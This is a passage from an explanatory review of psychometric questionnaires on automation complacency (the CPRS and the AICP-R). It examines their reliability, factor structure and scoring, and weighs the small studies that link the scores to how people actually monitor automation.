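The error matters most to anyone who uses individual scores. The standard error of measurement, which is the standard deviation times $\sqrt{1-\alpha}$, estimates how much a person's score typically varies by chance. It is 1.9 points if alpha is 0.90 and 3.2 points if alpha is 0.72, so the 95% margin around the trainee's score of 65 runs from about 61 to 69 in the first case and from about 59 to 71 in the second. At the lower alpha, the trainee, who seemed to be in the top eighth, may hardly differ from the average student.

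### The 2019 re-test

During development of the AICP-R, 475 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, responded to the 12 printed statements. They were 19 to 75 years old, with an average age of 35. Alpha for the 12 statements together was 0.74, which is acceptable for a measure in early development but not for one that researchers had used for 25 years. Confidence was the only one of the four factors with an alpha of at least 0.7.

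Some of the drop in overall alpha is due to the questionnaire being shorter. An alpha of 0.74 from 12 statements implies an average correlation between statements of about 0.19. With the same average correlation, 16 statements would have an alpha of about 0.79, which is slightly above the maximum the 1993 eigenvalues allow but clearly below the published 0.90.

The developers also ran a confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether a grouping chosen in advance fits new data. Two common measures of fit are the comparative fit index (CFI) and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA). Researchers usually want a CFI of at least 0.90 or 0.95, where 1 is perfect, and an RMSEA of no more than 0.08 or 0.06, where 0 is perfect. The original four factors fitted poorly, with a CFI of 0.71 and an RMSEA of 0.12. Treating all 12 statements as measures of one attitude hardly improved the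 fit, with a CFI of 0.76 and an RMSEA of 0.11.

One factor fitted slightly better than four, which is odd because a model with more factors is more flexible and should fit at least as well. This is probably because the four-factor model first gave negative error variances for two statements, which is impossible, and the developers had to set both to zero. Negative estimates often mean that a model does not suit the data.

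The correlations between the factors also suggest that some of the factors are not distinct. Reliance and trust correlated at 0.48, but their alphas were only 0.39 and 0.38. Alpha is roughly the correlation to expect between two interchangeable versions of the same short scale. The reliance statements were therefore related to the trust statements at least as strongly as the statements within either set were related to each other, so there is little reason to score the two sets separately.

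The developers offered three possible explanations for the poor fit:

- The original sample was small enough to have produced an unstable grouping.
- Some of the statements refer to technology that few people still use, so the answers may contain a lot of noise.
- The re-test used only 12 of the 16 scored statements.

The small sample could easily explain why the factors did not reappear, but it can't explain the fall in the alphas. The published alpha for safety requires a correlation of about 0.90 between its two statements among the students. With 139 people, chance might have moved that correlation by a few hundredths, but in 2019 it was about 0.20.

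Outdated technology is a more convincing explanation. Many of the people who answered in 2019 can't have programmed a video recorder for years, and some may never have used a card catalogue. The confidence factor, which covers medical scanners, surgery and aircraft, held up best, as this explanation predicts. But cash machines and cruise control were still in common use, and the factors that include them also held up poorly.

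Leaving four statements out of the re-test may have affected the overall alpha and the one-factor model. It can't have lowered the alphas for confidence, reliance, trust and safety, because all the omitted statements belonged to the general factor.

If the 1993 alphas were too high, the re-test result is much easier to explain. The eigenvalues implied that the students' answers to different statements were only weakly related, and the 2019 participants' answers were weakly related too. The change in technology may have made some statements worse, but there is no good evidence that the scale ever had the consistency later researchers credited it with.

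Many researchers have added all the CPRS answers into one total, while others have analysed the factors separately. The re-test supports neither practice, though a total avoids relying on scores based on only two statements. The developers advise anyone who still uses the scale to collect a large sample and examine how the statements relate to one another before deciding how to combine them. Researchers with 40 participants can't do this reliably, but they can report which statements they used, the direction of the response scale, and the alpha from their own data instead of the 0.90 from 1993.

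## The 2019 revision and other updates

The survey in which the CPRS performed poorly was mainly a test of its proposed successor. Its 475 respondents also rated ten new statements, which became the AICP-R. These statements don't name any machines, and half of them are about whether people monitor automation while it works, which the CPRS doesn't cover.

### Why the developers wrote new statements

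By 2019, many researchers saw complacency as a problem of attention, as Parasuraman and Manzey did in their model. Eye-tracking studies supported this view. In 2005, for example, Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman found that operators who missed automation errors had looked less at the part of the screen showing the automated process.

Most CPRS items are about whether machines are safe and dependable, so the developers wanted new statements about using and monitoring automation when people have many other tasks to do.

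The developers also had a practical reason for setting the statements in a busy day. They suspected that nearly everyone with no reason to look away would say they monitor often, and a question that everyone answers the same way can't measure differences between people.

They also avoided statements about particular machines, because these go out of date and because a questionnaire that covered each machine would keep getting longer as automation spreads.

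The lead developer, a specialist in trust in automation, wrote most of the statements from the research literature and stopped at ten, when new ones began to repeat earlier ones. The team kept all ten after seeing the data, so it did not inflate the scale's statistics by selecting statements that happened to do well in one sample. However, the scale's coverage depends heavily on one expert's view of what complacency involves.

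### The ten statements and their scoring

Respondents answer on the same five-point scale as in the CPRS. Two of the Monitoring statements favour watching the machine, so the scorer reverses their scores. The table paraphrases the statements and gives their average scores from the 2019 survey, after any reversal.

| Scale | Statement in brief | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
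| Alleviating Workload | Delegating to automation makes sense when I have a lot to do | 4.02 | 0.72 |
| Alleviating Workload | In a busy life, I would let automation handle some tasks | 4.09 | 0.73 |
| Alleviating Workload | Automation should lighten people's work | 4.22 | 0.66 |
| Alleviating Workload | With automation helping, it makes sense to attend more to my other tasks | 4.02 | 0.71 |
| Alleviating Workload | Interruptions bother me less when automation covers some of the work | 3.82 | 0.79 |
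| Monitoring | I should pay attention to how an automated aid performs (reversed) | 1.99 | 0.71 |
| Monitoring | Constant monitoring wastes time | 2.82 | 1.03 |
| Monitoring | I am likely to watch for errors even when busy (reversed) | 2.75 | 0.99 |
| Monitoring | Running automation doesn't usually need much attention | 3.05 | 1.03 |
| Monitoring | Careful watching takes time from better things | 3.44 | 0.96 |

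Suppose a dispatcher at a haulage firm uses software that plans delivery routes. The dispatcher strongly agrees with the first three Alleviating Workload statements and agrees with the other two, which gives a score of 5 + 5 + 5 + 4 + 4 = 23 out of 25.

On the Monitoring scale, the dispatcher disagrees that constant monitoring wastes time (2) and that running automation needs little attention (2), and is neutral about whether watching takes time from better things (3). The dispatcher agrees with both reversed statements, so each 4 becomes a 2. The Monitoring score is 2 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 11 out of 25.

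The dispatcher gladly hands work to the software and then watches it. People in the survey averaged about 20.2 on Alleviating Workload and 14.1 on Monitoring, so the dispatcher is about one standard deviation above average on the first and nearly one below on the second. The Monitoring scale's name is misleading, because a high score means *little* monitoring. It is also easy to forget to reverse the two statements, which would raise the dispatcher's Monitoring score to 15 and make a watchful person look slightly neglectful.

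The 2019 article gives two different averages for the Monitoring scale. The five statements average 2.81, but the table of correlations gives 3.00, with a standard deviation of 0.60. The statement-level figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.69 and reproduce the scale's published alpha, so they are probably the ones to use when comparing scores with the survey.

The wording of the Monitoring statements matters because there are only five of them. People agreed quite strongly that they *should* pay attention to an automated aid, with an average of 4.01 before reversal. They agreed less, with an average of 3.25, that when busy they were "likely to watch automation carefully for errors". It is easier to agree that one should monitor automation than to claim that one does, and the statement about habit seems more useful for predicting behaviour. The "should" statement also had the lowest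 loading of the five, at 0.49.

The developers say the Monitoring scale concerns attitudes under high workload, but only one of its five statements mentions having a lot to do, and one other mentions competing interests. A respondent could rate the other three while imagining a light workload.

Some kinds of automation need more attention than others, and a ventilator needs far more than a dishwasher. Two people with identical habits could therefore score differently because one was thinking of kitchen appliances and the other of driving. The scale also sets no standard for how much monitoring is enough, so the score reflects an inclination not to watch, which may or may not be an inclination to watch too little.

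### Two scores and no total

For the survey, the developers paid 500 Mechanical Turk workers 50 cents each to answer 60 questions. They removed 16 people who failed at least two of three checks for careless answering, one of which was for long runs of the same answer. They removed another nine whose combinations of answers were extreme.

They then divided the remaining 475 people at random. They ran an exploratory factor analysis on the answers of 239 people to find a grouping of the items, then a confirmatory analysis on the answers of the other 236 to test whether the same grouping fitted. This guards against a grouping that is a fluke of one set of answers. It is less of a safeguard against peculiarities of Mechanical Turk workers, who made up both halves.

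The developers chose the number of factors using parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it captures more variance than expected from random data. This is generally stricter than keeping every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, as Singh and colleagues did. The parallel analysis indicated two factors.

The division is visible even without factor analysis. In the full sample, the average correlation is about 0.51 between Alleviating Workload statements, about 0.40 between Monitoring statements, and only about 0.07 between statements from different scales.

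In the confirmatory half, the two-factor model had a CFI of 0.92 and an RMSEA of 0.08. The Tucker-Lewis index (TLI), which resembles the CFI but penalises complicated models more, was 0.89. The developers called this fit "adequate", which is about right. The CFI and RMSEA just meet the lenient standards, the TLI just misses its usual minimum of 0.90, and none of the three meets the stricter standards.

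The two-factor model is imperfect, but it fits the data far better than a one-factor model, which treats the ten statements as measuring a single attitude. Chi-squared, which measures the mismatch between a model and the data, was 84 for two factors and 318 for one.

Some of the imperfection may come from the two reversed statements. They correlate at 0.41, compared with the 0.31 or so implied by their loadings. The extra correlation probably reflects how people respond to reversed wording rather than anything about monitoring.

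The two factors correlated at 0.21 after correction for measurement error, so they share only about 4% of their variance. The developers concluded that the factors are separate scales rather than parts of one construct. In their interpretation, deciding whether to use automation and deciding whether to check it are different decisions, and people who tend to be careless about one are not necessarily careless about the other.

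A total score would hide this difference. The dispatcher's total is 23 + 11 = 34 out of 50. A colleague who scores 14 on Alleviating Workload and 20 on Monitoring would also total 34, but that colleague is reluctant to use the software and hardly looks at it once it is running. Both totals are close to the survey average of 34.2.

Calculating alpha for all ten statements would not reveal the problem. The published correlations and standard deviations imply an alpha of about 0.76 for the total score, which would seem acceptable for a new measure.

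The separate alphas were 0.84 for Alleviating Workload and 0.77 for Monitoring. Those are good values for five-statement scales, but they still leave wide margins around one person's score. The standard error of measurement on the Monitoring scale is about 1.7 points, so the 95% margin around the dispatcher's score of 11 runs from about 8 to about 14, the survey average.

A different weakness of Alleviating Workload is that all its statements favour automation, so a person who agrees with every statement without reading it scores 20, almost exactly the survey average. The average is also close to the top of the scale, which leaves little room to distinguish people who are keen on automation from those who are extremely keen.

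Alleviating Workload correlated at 0.54 with the older questionnaire, the CPRS, while Monitoring correlated at only 0.05. Results from studies that used the CPRS might therefore apply to some extent to Alleviating Workload, but not to Monitoring. Researchers who switch from the CPRS to the Monitoring scale are measuring something else, so their new scores aren't comparable with the old ones.

### The test against stated monitoring

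In the 2019 survey, the developers asked people to imagine being very busy and to rate how often they would monitor the automation in five hypothetical situations, from 1 (never) to 5 (constantly). The situations included riding in a self-driving car and using the autopilot of a passenger jet full of people.

The Monitoring scale correlated at −0.38 with this stated monitoring. With 475 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to −0.45, so the relationship is unlikely to be due to chance. Assuming bell-shaped distributions, about 62% of people in the upper half on the Monitoring scale would be in the lower half on stated monitoring, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Alleviating Workload correlated at −0.07 and the CPRS at −0.08, and neither differed significantly from zero.

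#### Reading the numbers correctly

The article's abstract gives the Monitoring result as a correlation, "r = -0.42", but the developers' table lists −0.42 as an unstandardised coefficient from a regression that predicted stated monitoring from several scores at once. This means that among people with the same CPRS and Alleviating Workload scores, those who averaged one point higher per statement on Monitoring said they would monitor 0.42 points less on the five-point scale.

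A correlation has no units, whereas an unstandardised coefficient changes if someone rescales either questionnaire. If the developers had used Monitoring totals instead of averages per statement, the coefficient would have been about −0.08 and the correlation would still have been −0.38. Anyone who combines this study with others, or quotes its result, should use −0.38. (The coefficient also fits a standard deviation of 0.69 for the Monitoring scale better than the 0.60 in the correlation table.)

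One sentence in the article's results section wrongly describes people with higher Monitoring scores as less complacent. Agreeing that "constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time" raises the Monitoring score, while answering "constantly" about the self-driving car raises the separate stated monitoring score. The two scores are negatively correlated, so people with higher Monitoring scores said they would check the car less.

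The regression predicts that someone with average scores on the other two questionnaires would score about 4.1 on stated monitoring if they averaged 2 per Monitoring statement, and about 3.2 if they averaged 4.

The slip may have come from the article's label for the outcome, "hypothetical complacency", because a high score actually means frequent checking. The discussion section gives the correct direction, and another survey result is consistent with it. People who expected automation to perform very well scored higher on the Monitoring scale and said they would check less often.

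#### How much the test shows

The Monitoring scale had a large advantage in this comparison because its statements are about almost the same thing as the outcome. One statement is about watching automation carefully when busy, and the outcome was how often people said they would monitor automation when busy. Respondents answered both within minutes of each other, so a person who wanted to seem careful, or just consistent, would have given matching answers. Alleviating Workload and the CPRS hardly mention monitoring, so their failure to predict stated monitoring is weaker evidence against them than it seems.

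A correlation of −0.38 is not very strong for questions this similar. Correcting for measurement error in both questionnaires strengthens it only to about −0.48. Much of the variation in what people said they would do in a jet or a self-driving car was therefore unrelated to what they said about automation in general.

The developers had also written five situations about less dangerous automation, such as a robot vacuum cleaner and a spell checker, but dropped them because the answers formed a separate factor and seemed to be mostly noise. The remaining situations test how people say they would treat dangerous machines, though few of the respondents can have supervised an autopilot. The separate factor is also evidence against the idea of one general tendency across all technologies, but it is weak evidence because the answers were so noisy.

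The developers acknowledged that hypothetical behaviour does not always match real behaviour, and that their outcome measure was new and itself needed testing. They cited research by Charles Holt and Susan Laury in which people became more risk-averse as real stakes rose. If people likewise watch dangerous machines more closely than they predict they will, most may monitor so much that there would be few differences for any questionnaire to predict.

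They mainly asked for studies that record behaviour, either by tracking people's eyes or by timing how long they take to notice a failure. They wanted these studies to include the CPRS as well, to test whether the Monitoring scale adds anything to it. They also suggested that Alleviating Workload might better predict a different behaviour, namely whether people switch the automation on when they could do the job by hand.

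They also acknowledged that their respondents mostly knew automation through low-stakes products such as car navigation, and that airline pilots and other professionals might answer differently. Because each person answered only once, the survey couldn't show whether scores would be similar a few months later.

### A modernised CPRS from Utah

Some researchers preferred updating the old questionnaire to replacing it. In *Automation-Related Complacency into the 21st Century*, Radley, at the University of Utah, rewrote the CPRS statements to refer to current technology. A statement about searching a card catalogue became one about searching for a keyword in an online article. Another describes paying by card at a petrol station and not taking a receipt because the transfer is free of errors. This statement is closer to monitoring than most of the originals, since a receipt lets the customer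 check the payment.

Radley objected that the AICP-R drops the original four factors and that its generic wording can hide differences between, for instance, cars with more and less automation. Radley also doubted the quality of data from Mechanical Turk and argued that the emphasis on workload departs from the original meaning of complacency potential.

The objection about workload has some basis in the 1993 theory, which treated high workload as a condition that turns the potential for complacency into behaviour, not as part of that potential. But it is hard to ask about a disposition that appears only when people are busy without mentioning workload. The objection about generic wording is stronger, and the developers of the AICP-R had already conceded it.

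However, the Utah study does not offer a tested alternative. Radley gave the new statements to 99 psychology undergraduates, with seven answer options instead of five. Radley sorted the statements into the original confidence, reliance, trust and safety groups without a factor analysis. Those groups had fitted poorly in the 2019 re-test, and Radley acknowledged that the new wording might have changed them. The paper reports no alphas and prints only three of the statements, so readers cannot judge the questionnaire's consistency or use it.

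Radley mainly wanted to see whether people who use a technology often have higher complacency scores. Radley asked students about 13 uses of technology and kept six on which their answers varied enough. For each of the six, Radley compared heavier and lighter users on all four groups of statements, leaving out students exactly at the median. Two of the 24 comparisons were significant, and both involved the same technology, which Radley does not name. Its heavier users averaged 19.4 on confidence, and its lighter users averaged 16.9.

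About one significant result in 24 would be expected by chance. The difference in confidence (p = 0.002) is right at the threshold under the usual correction for 24 comparisons, and the difference in trust (p = 0.013) falls well short of it. Radley reported that the predictions were not supported. Correlating use with complacency scores would have been a better test than dividing the students into two groups, because it would have kept the students at the median and the differences within each group.

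### Translations, re-tests and professional samples

The AICP-R has become known outside aviation and driving research. *MORPHEUS* (2025), a framework for studying human factors in cybersecurity, lists it next to the CPRS as a ten-item questionnaire about using and monitoring automation under high workload. Someone who picks it from such a list could easily miss that it produces two scores that should be kept separate.

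A limited, English-only search covering 2020 to 2026 found no translation of the AICP-R, no independent re-test of its two factors and no study of how its statements work among professional operators. Such work may exist, particularly in other languages. For now, the evidence for the two scales appears to come from 475 American-style online workers who answered on one occasion.

In *When humans stop thinking* (2026), Le and Kunz reported six experiments on how accountability affects what they call AI complacency, the tendency to neglect checking AI output. They did not test the AICP-R. In one experiment, 160 retail employees read an AI-written summary of customer reviews that wrongly reported praise for a product's colour options. Employees who felt less accountable for checking scored higher on AI complacency, and those with higher scores were more likely to accept the false summary.

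Readiness to use AI, effort spent learning to use it and years of retail experience made no significant difference to the employees' complacency. Le and Kunz took this as a sign that the design of the job matters more than the individual. But felt accountability explained only about 6% of the variation in complacency, so personal differences that the experiment did not measure could explain much of the rest.

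The retail task is also an example of work that the AICP-R may fit poorly. The scale's Monitoring statements are mostly about watching a machine while it runs, as a pilot watches an autopilot, but the employees were reading a finished document. Someone doing that work might check every line the system writes without ever "watching" it, and it is unclear how that person should answer the statements.

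An organisation that wants to use the AICP-R with its own staff can check some of this with little effort. With 60 dispatchers, it could not repeat the factor analysis, but it could calculate the two alphas and see whether nearly everyone gives the same answer to any statement. This is most likely to happen with the statement that people should pay attention to an automated aid. Online workers already agreed with it strongly, and perhaps almost nobody whose job is to supervise a machine would be willing to disagree.

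## Testing scores against observed monitoring

Few studies have compared complacency questionnaires with how people monitor automation. In two small samples, people with high CPRS scores seemed to miss more automation failures, at least in some conditions. Other researchers found no link, or found differences in scores without matching differences in behaviour. Most of these tests were too small to be conclusive, and all used measures of monitoring that had weaknesses.

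### Ways of measuring monitoring

The most common measure is detection rate, the share of automation failures that a person catches. Parasuraman and colleagues used it in the multitask experiment. Detection rate is easy to record and matters in practice, but it measures monitoring only indirectly.

In that experiment, a fault that the automation missed lasted ten seconds. If one look is enough to spot it, someone who looks at the gauges every ten seconds will catch every fault, someone who looks every 12 seconds about 83%, and someone who looks every 30 seconds about a third. The last two figures are close to what the variable and constant groups achieved. But a person who looks every two seconds will score no better than one who looks every ten, so the measure can't separate careful people from very careful ones.

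People can also raise their detection rate by pressing the key whenever a pointer looks slightly odd. Some researchers therefore use a statistic called A′, which accounts for false alarms. It is 0.5 for someone who is guessing and 1 for someone who makes no mistakes.

Response time, the delay between a failure and the person's reaction, can reveal differences among people who catch every failure. But it can be measured only for failures that are caught. If one operator notices two faults out of ten, each after three seconds, and another notices all ten after an average of five seconds, the first looks like the better monitor by response time alone. In the multitask experiment, a researcher who recorded only response times would have missed the difference between the constant and variable groups.

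Eye-tracking shows how often people check more directly than failure detection does. It also produces much more data, because a person may look at a display hundreds of times in an hour but encounter only a few failures. However, people can look at a reading without taking it in, and the researcher still needs a standard for how often they should look.

#### Checking against a known standard

Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey used such a standard in a 2008 experiment. Twenty-four people operated a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. Participants could look up information to verify the aid's advice, and the experimenters recorded how much of that information they looked up. For example, someone who looks at three of the four readings needed to confirm a leak has done 75% of the necessary checking.

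Participants often checked the advice less than they should have. Those who followed the aid's false recommendations tended to have checked poorly, but poor checking did not always lead to this error.

This method counts incomplete checking as complacency even when the aid is right, which avoids the circularity of the 2010 definition. But it works only if checking leaves a record and the experimenters know exactly which information a full check requires. Even then, opening a reading doesn't prove that the person compared it with the diagnosis.

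The 2008 experiment was mainly about training. Participants who had experienced the aid failing during training checked its advice significantly more thoroughly afterwards, although the training did not eliminate complacency.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tried the same approach with an alarm system that sometimes failed to sound, again with 24 participants. Some experienced missed alarms in training, while the others were only told that failures might occur. Experiencing missed alarms made participants less complacent about the alarms and reduced their errors of omission. It did not affect how well they checked the aid's diagnoses or how often they followed a wrong one.

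Anyone testing a questionnaire should therefore give all participants the same training, because otherwise differences in experience will look like differences in disposition. The second experiment also suggests that people can be wary of one function of an aid while trusting another. If so, whether a questionnaire appears to work may depend on which function the experimenters record.

### The number of failures each person meets

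Good automation rarely fails, so some experiments stage only one failure. This is realistic and is enough to compare two large groups, but it gives each participant only a hit or a miss. A careful person who happens to be looking elsewhere may therefore score worse than a careless one who happens to see the failure.

A simple model shows how unreliable such a score is. Suppose people's true chances of catching a failure have a mean of $\bar{p}$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and each person meets $k$ failures. If a person's chance stays the same from one failure to the next, the reliability of the detection rate is

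$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \left(\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) - \sigma^2\right)/k}$$

The table uses a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, which puts about two-thirds of people between 0.3 and 0.7. The last column gives the strongest correlation that a perfect questionnaire could be expected to show.

| Failures per person | Reliability of detection rate | Strongest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
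| 1 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

With one failure, a questionnaire whose true correlation with monitoring is −0.40 would be expected to show about −0.16.

Adding failures makes the score more reliable, but it also changes the behavior being measured. People learn to watch automation that fails 20 times in an hour, unless they are too busy to notice the failures. Measuring gaze and information checking avoids this problem because experimenters can record both during an hour without failures.

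### Evidence that high scorers miss more failures

Singh et al. gave the CPRS to the 24 non-pilots in their flight simulation and compared the scores with detection rates. Among people with high CPRS scores, the correlation was −0.42, so those in this group with more complacency potential tended to catch fewer failures. Singh et al. called the relationship modest.

The result is also very imprecise. If the high scorers were the upper half of the sample, there were 12 of them. To find a confidence interval, a statistician would first transform the correlation:

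$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} = -0.448$$

The standard error of $z$ is $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, or one-third for 12 people, so the 95% interval for $z$ runs from −1.10 to 0.21. This corresponds to correlations from about −0.80 to 0.20, so the true link could be very strong or nonexistent. With 12 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 in size to be statistically significant.

It is also unclear why the link should exist only among high scorers. To show that the two halves differed, Singh et al. would have needed a correlation of about +0.44 among the 12 low scorers, which would mean that those with more complacency potential caught *more* failures.

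If the link was the same throughout the sample, the correlation for all 24 people should have been stronger than for the upper half, which covers only part of the range of scores. With normally distributed scores, −0.42 in the upper half corresponds to about −0.61 overall. That would have been clearly significant, but the abstract gives a figure only for the high scorers. The overall correlation was therefore probably weaker than −0.61, and the choice of subgroup may have made the link look stronger than it was.

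As in the multitask experiment, people whose automation had constant reliability detected fewer failures. If Singh et al. pooled the two reliability conditions, having a few more high scorers in one than in the other could have created a correlation or hidden one. If they used only the constant condition, there may have been as few as six high scorers.

#### The NASA study

The other positive result comes from the 2001 NASA study that split 40 undergraduates at their median CPRS score. The students did a similar multitask simulation in two 40-minute sessions a day apart.

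Published summaries of the study disagree. Gawron reports that high scorers were worse at monitoring in general. Prinzel (2002), in *Research on Hazardous States of Awareness and Physiological Factors in Aerospace Operations*, reports that only high scorers whose automation had constant reliability were significantly worse at detecting failures, as measured by A′, and that everyone else performed about equally. Prinzel led the study, so the narrower version is probably right. It also fits the theory better, since constant reliability should turn the potential for complacency into behaviour, and Prinzel says the researchers had predicted this result.

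DeVries (2001), in *An Examination of Individual Differences in Monitoring for Automation Failures*, also concluded that personality influences who becomes complacent. But DeVries was one of Prinzel's co-authors and examined the same three traits in the same year, so the thesis probably reports the same experiment and doesn't independently confirm the finding.

The reported effect is suspiciously large. Prinzel gives an F-value of 11.49 for the interaction between CPRS group and reliability. If each combination of group and reliability had ten students, and three of the four combinations performed identically, then high scorers did about 2.1 standard deviations worse than low scorers when reliability was constant, so the average high scorer did worse than about 98% of the low scorers. A correlation of −0.4 between questionnaire score and performance would produce a gap of only about 0.7 standard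 deviations.

High scorers were also worse at tracking, with an average error of 30.15 compared with 15.98 for low scorers. This is odd because tracking was a manual task, and a person who neglects the automated task should, if anything, have more attention left for the manual ones. Perhaps the high scorers were worse at the simulation in general or less motivated. They also rated their workload higher, at 57 compared with 47 for low scorers. But a general weakness doesn't explain why high scorers with variable automation detected failures as well as anyone else.

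CPRS scores correlated at 0.60 with proneness to boredom and at 0.71 with everyday cognitive failures, such as not noticing signposts. The second figure is hard to believe, because the CPRS's statements are about things like cash machines and medical scanners. If the scale had an alpha of 0.74, as in the 2019 re-test, it would share at least two-thirds of its reliable variance with cognitive failures.

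The boredom figures are strange too. On a boredom proneness questionnaire with 28 yes-or-no items, high scorers on the CPRS averaged 25.87 and low scorers 14.85. The F-value that Prinzel reports for this gap implies a correlation of about 0.80 between boredom proneness and being in the high group. Splitting scores into two groups normally weakens a correlation, so we would expect the 0.60 that Gawron reports to fall to about 0.48.

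It is also unclear whether the researchers corrected for the study's reversed answer scale. If they did not, the result contradicts the theory. Prinzel calls the result unsurprising, which suggests that they did correct for it.

#### The cost of a median split

Even without these problems, splitting people at the median was a poor way to analyse the scores. It treats someone just above the median as the same as the highest scorer and as different from someone just below. If scores are normally distributed, the split reduces a correlation by about a fifth. A study that splits 40 people this way is about as likely to detect a weak link as one that uses the full scores of 25 people.

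### Results that do not fit

Prinzel also describes a study of 30 people that raises doubts about the CPRS. The researchers grouped participants by self-efficacy, meaning confidence in their ability to accomplish tasks. The more confident group had lower complacency scores and generally performed better. Under high workload, however, they did not hand the tracking task to the automation when they could have, and they caught fewer failures than the less confident group.

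In theory, people with high complacency scores should do worse when workload is high. The study did not test this directly, because the researchers grouped people by self-efficacy, and refusing to use automation is a different problem from failing to check it. But the study shows how a low complacency score could go with poor monitoring, since someone who insists on doing everything by hand may be too busy to watch the gauges.

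#### Older and younger adults

Leidheiser (2016), in *The Effects of Age and Working Memory Demands on Automation-Induced Complacency*, compared 40 adults with an average age of 18 and 42 with an average age of 70. In a simulated drone mission, participants had to find the closest pair of friendly and enemy units on a grid while watching for a radio call sign. A computer-generated table listed distances between units, but it was wrong in 4 of every 20 trials. The table listed all nine possible pairs in half of the 160 trials (information automation) and only the top three, with the shortest distance first, in the other half (decision automation).

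Older adults had higher CPRS scores than younger adults, averaging 46.8 compared with 43.1, a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations. (Averages this size suggest that Leidheiser used the 12-statement version.) If the scores reflected a readiness to be complacent, the wrong tables should have misled older adults more often, but the age groups hardly differed.

| Proportion of correct choices | Younger adults | Older adults |
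|---|---|---|
| Information automation, table right | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Information automation, table wrong | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Decision automation, table right | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Decision automation, table wrong | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Leidheiser contrasts this result, a difference in scores without a difference in behaviour, with a 2005 experiment by Ho, Wheatley and Scialfa, in which people used an imperfect aid for managing medication. Older adults depended on the aid more than younger adults did, but their CPRS scores were no higher. Leidheiser concludes that the CPRS may not consistently indicate actual complacency.

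That is a reasonable conclusion, but comparing age groups is an indirect way to test a questionnaire. Leidheiser did not report how CPRS scores correlated with behaviour. Age correlated at 0.39 with CPRS scores. If the scores correlated at 0.30 with complacent behaviour, and age had no other influence, age should correlate with that behaviour at 0.39 × 0.30, or about 0.12. The observed correlation between age and complacent behaviour was −0.10 for decision automation, with a 95% interval from about −0.31 to 0.12, so the result is only just compatible with a questionnaire of moderate validity.

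Older adults had 20 seconds for each trial and younger adults only 10, which may also have helped the older adults check the table. Leidheiser doubted this, partly because the older adults typically finished with about 10 seconds to spare.

The behavioural measure was also noisy. Leidheiser calculated how much each person's accuracy and speed differed between when the table was right and when it was wrong, then combined the two differences into one score. A difference between two measurements is often less reliable than either of them. If both have a reliability of 0.80 and they correlate at 0.60, the reliability of the difference is only 0.50. The speed component probably added little except noise, because younger adults using decision automation averaged 4.92 seconds when the table was wrong and 4.91 when it was right.

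People made many mistakes even when the table was right, so some of their mistakes with a wrong table probably came from misreading the grid rather than from complacency. Leidheiser thought the task was too easy to produce much complacency, since participants could always see the grid and do the task without the table. They also faced no penalty for mistakes.

Participants also completed the CPRS after the simulation, and working with a table that was wrong in 32 trials may have changed their opinions of automation in general. To test whether scores predict monitoring, researchers should give the questionnaire first, preferably on an earlier day so that people don't behave in line with answers they have just given.

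#### Eye movements in research on selection

Psychologists in the German Aerospace Centre department that selects pilots and air traffic controllers wanted to distinguish people who monitor well from those who monitor poorly. *The effect of complacency potential on human operators' monitoring behavior in aviation* (2011) describes an air traffic simulation they developed for this purpose. Participants either monitored an automatic process or controlled the traffic by hand, and the researchers recorded eye movements during monitoring.

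"Technology-related complacency" had no effect on either activity. Other traits did seem to matter for manual control, including people's tolerance of ambiguity.

This null result deserves attention because gaze is a more direct measure than detection rate, and because it comes from people who could have used a questionnaire that worked. Its weight depends on the sample size and confidence interval, which are not in the abstract. "No effect" could mean a correlation close to zero or a moderate one that was not statistically significant.

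### The results together

The AICP-R has even less behavioural evidence. A limited search for studies up to 2026 found none that compared its scores with observed monitoring. At least one research group has collected complacency scores before a simulated life-support task, but used them to help predict trust, workload and situation awareness. The main evidence for the Monitoring scale is still its correlation with what people said they would do in hypothetical situations.

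Questionnaire studies of work with automation can't fill this gap. *Automation Effects in Train Driving with Train Protection Systems* (Giesemann, 2013) examined personal and task-related factors in a job where monitoring matters, but its keywords describe it as a questionnaire study, and drivers' answers don't show how closely they watched their signals.

| Study | People | Questionnaire | Behaviour recorded | Result |
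|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh et al. | 24 non-pilots | CPRS | Detection rate | r = −0.42 among high scorers |
| Prinzel, main study | 40 undergraduates | CPRS | Detection of failures (A′) | High scorers worse, but only with constant reliability |
| Prinzel, self-efficacy study | 30 people | CPRS | Detection rate | Not a direct test; the group with lower scores did worse under high workload |
| Ho, Wheatley and Scialfa | Younger and older adults | CPRS | Dependence on a medication aid | Older adults depended on it more, but their scores were no higher |
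| Leidheiser | 82 younger and older adults | CPRS | Accuracy and speed with right and wrong advice | Older adults had higher scores but were no more complacent |
| *The effect of complacency potential on human operators' monitoring behavior in aviation* | Number not in abstract | Measure of technology-related complacency | Eye movements | No effect |
| None found | – | AICP-R | – | – |

Other researchers collected CPRS scores in experiments during the 2010s, so the table is probably incomplete. Null results are also easy to overlook, because an article may mention them in only one sentence or leave them out.

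### A weak link or weak tests

The results may be mixed because questionnaire scores are only weakly related to how people monitor, or because the studies were too small and their measures too noisy to detect a link that exists.

Measurement error weakens a correlation in a predictable way. If $\rho$ is the true correlation, $r_{xx}$ the reliability of the questionnaire and $r_{yy}$ the reliability of the behavioural measure, the expected correlation is

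$$r = \rho\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}$$

The Monitoring scale's alpha of 0.77 can serve as the reliability of the questionnaire. Nobody has published the reliability of the behavioural measure, but 0.50 is a plausible assumption, close to what five failures per person gave in the earlier example. If the true correlation is 0.30 in size, then

$$r = 0.30 \times \sqrt{0.77 \times 0.50} \approx 0.19$$

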